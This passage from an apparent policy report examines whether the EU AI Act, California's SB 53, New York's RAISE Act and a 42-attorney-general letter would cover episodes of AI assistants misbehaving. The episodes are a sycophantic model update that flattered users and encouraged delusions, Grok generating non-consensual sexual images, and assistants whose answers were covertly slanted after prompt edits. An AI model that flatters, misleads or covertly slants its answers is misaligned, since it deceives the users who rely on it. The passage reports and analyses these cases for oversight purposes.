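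The law amending the EU's AI Act specifically addresses one behaviour from these episodes by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It took effect nearly a year after people began using Grok to make such images on a large scale. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, but a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the harm, which is difficult when an assistant's answers are only slightly slanted.

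### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

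The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes almost every episode described so far. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If an update made an assistant encourage delusions and 60 people died after separate conversations over several months, the deaths would probably not count as one incident, and encouraging a delusion is not one of the listed acts. The legislature wrote the definition with sudden disasters in mind, but an update to every user's assistant can cause harm spread across a huge number of conversations.

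The rules on unauthorised changes are similarly narrow. Tampering with a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. The unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025 changed its prompt, not its weights, and caused no known injury.

Developers must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers decide how much modification is substantial and describe their method in their safety frameworks. The report covers the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. OpenAI could have published a complete report on the April update without mentioning flattery. The law protects whistleblowers only when they warn about catastrophic risk or breaches of the act, so it would not cover a tester who told the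 state that a model was too sycophantic.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's law. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, so the $90 billion selloff in Alphabet's shares after the Gemini affair would not have met the threshold.

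One provision requires large developers to file a statement with a new state office in New York. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership changes. The statement doesn't have to name the people who can edit the assistant's prompt.

### The attorneys general's letter

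On 9 December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Luka (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The letter contains the closest official description of the April 2025 update. It warns that giving thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too much influence in training can make a model sycophantic, citing OpenAI's own explanation of what had gone wrong.

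The letter makes 16 demands. Before a release, companies should test for sycophantic and "delusional" outputs and publish the results. They should recall a product if they can't stop dangerous outputs. They should separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, and name executives responsible for the outcome. They should also let independent researchers test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. After a failure, a company should log the incident publicly, disclose the specific changes it made to training and testing, and notify users who were exposed.

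Besides the sycophancy test, two of these could have made a difference in April 2025. Separating safety from revenue might have given the testers' objections more weight. If OpenAI had notified users, a person who had just received glowing feedback on a business plan would have learned that it came from a faulty version. A message in the app to everyone who had used the update would have been a simple way to do this.

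The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. They argued that failing to add safeguards may break existing state laws on defective products, unfair or deceptive practices, warnings to users and children's privacy. Because the letter is not itself a law, a state that wanted to enforce a demand would have to sue under one of those laws, as Virginia and Oregon have done over Grok's images, and persuade a court that the law already requires the change.

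Political slant gets less attention. The letter defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, which covers Grok's claims about "white genocide". It also asks companies to report where their models could show bias. But an assistant can slant its answers by choosing among accurate facts, as Grok could under the February instruction. A state could call that deceptive if the company had advertised the assistant as neutral. Otherwise, the main American rules on slant are the federal purchasing requirements, which don't apply to what the public uses.

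Banning slanted assistants would be a risky way to fill this gap. Officials would have to decide what a neutral answer is, and a government that controlled that decision could steer every assistant at once. Requiring companies to publish each change to the model or its prompt, and to let outsiders test the public version, would carry less of that risk. Owners could still slant an assistant, but it would be much harder to do so secretly.
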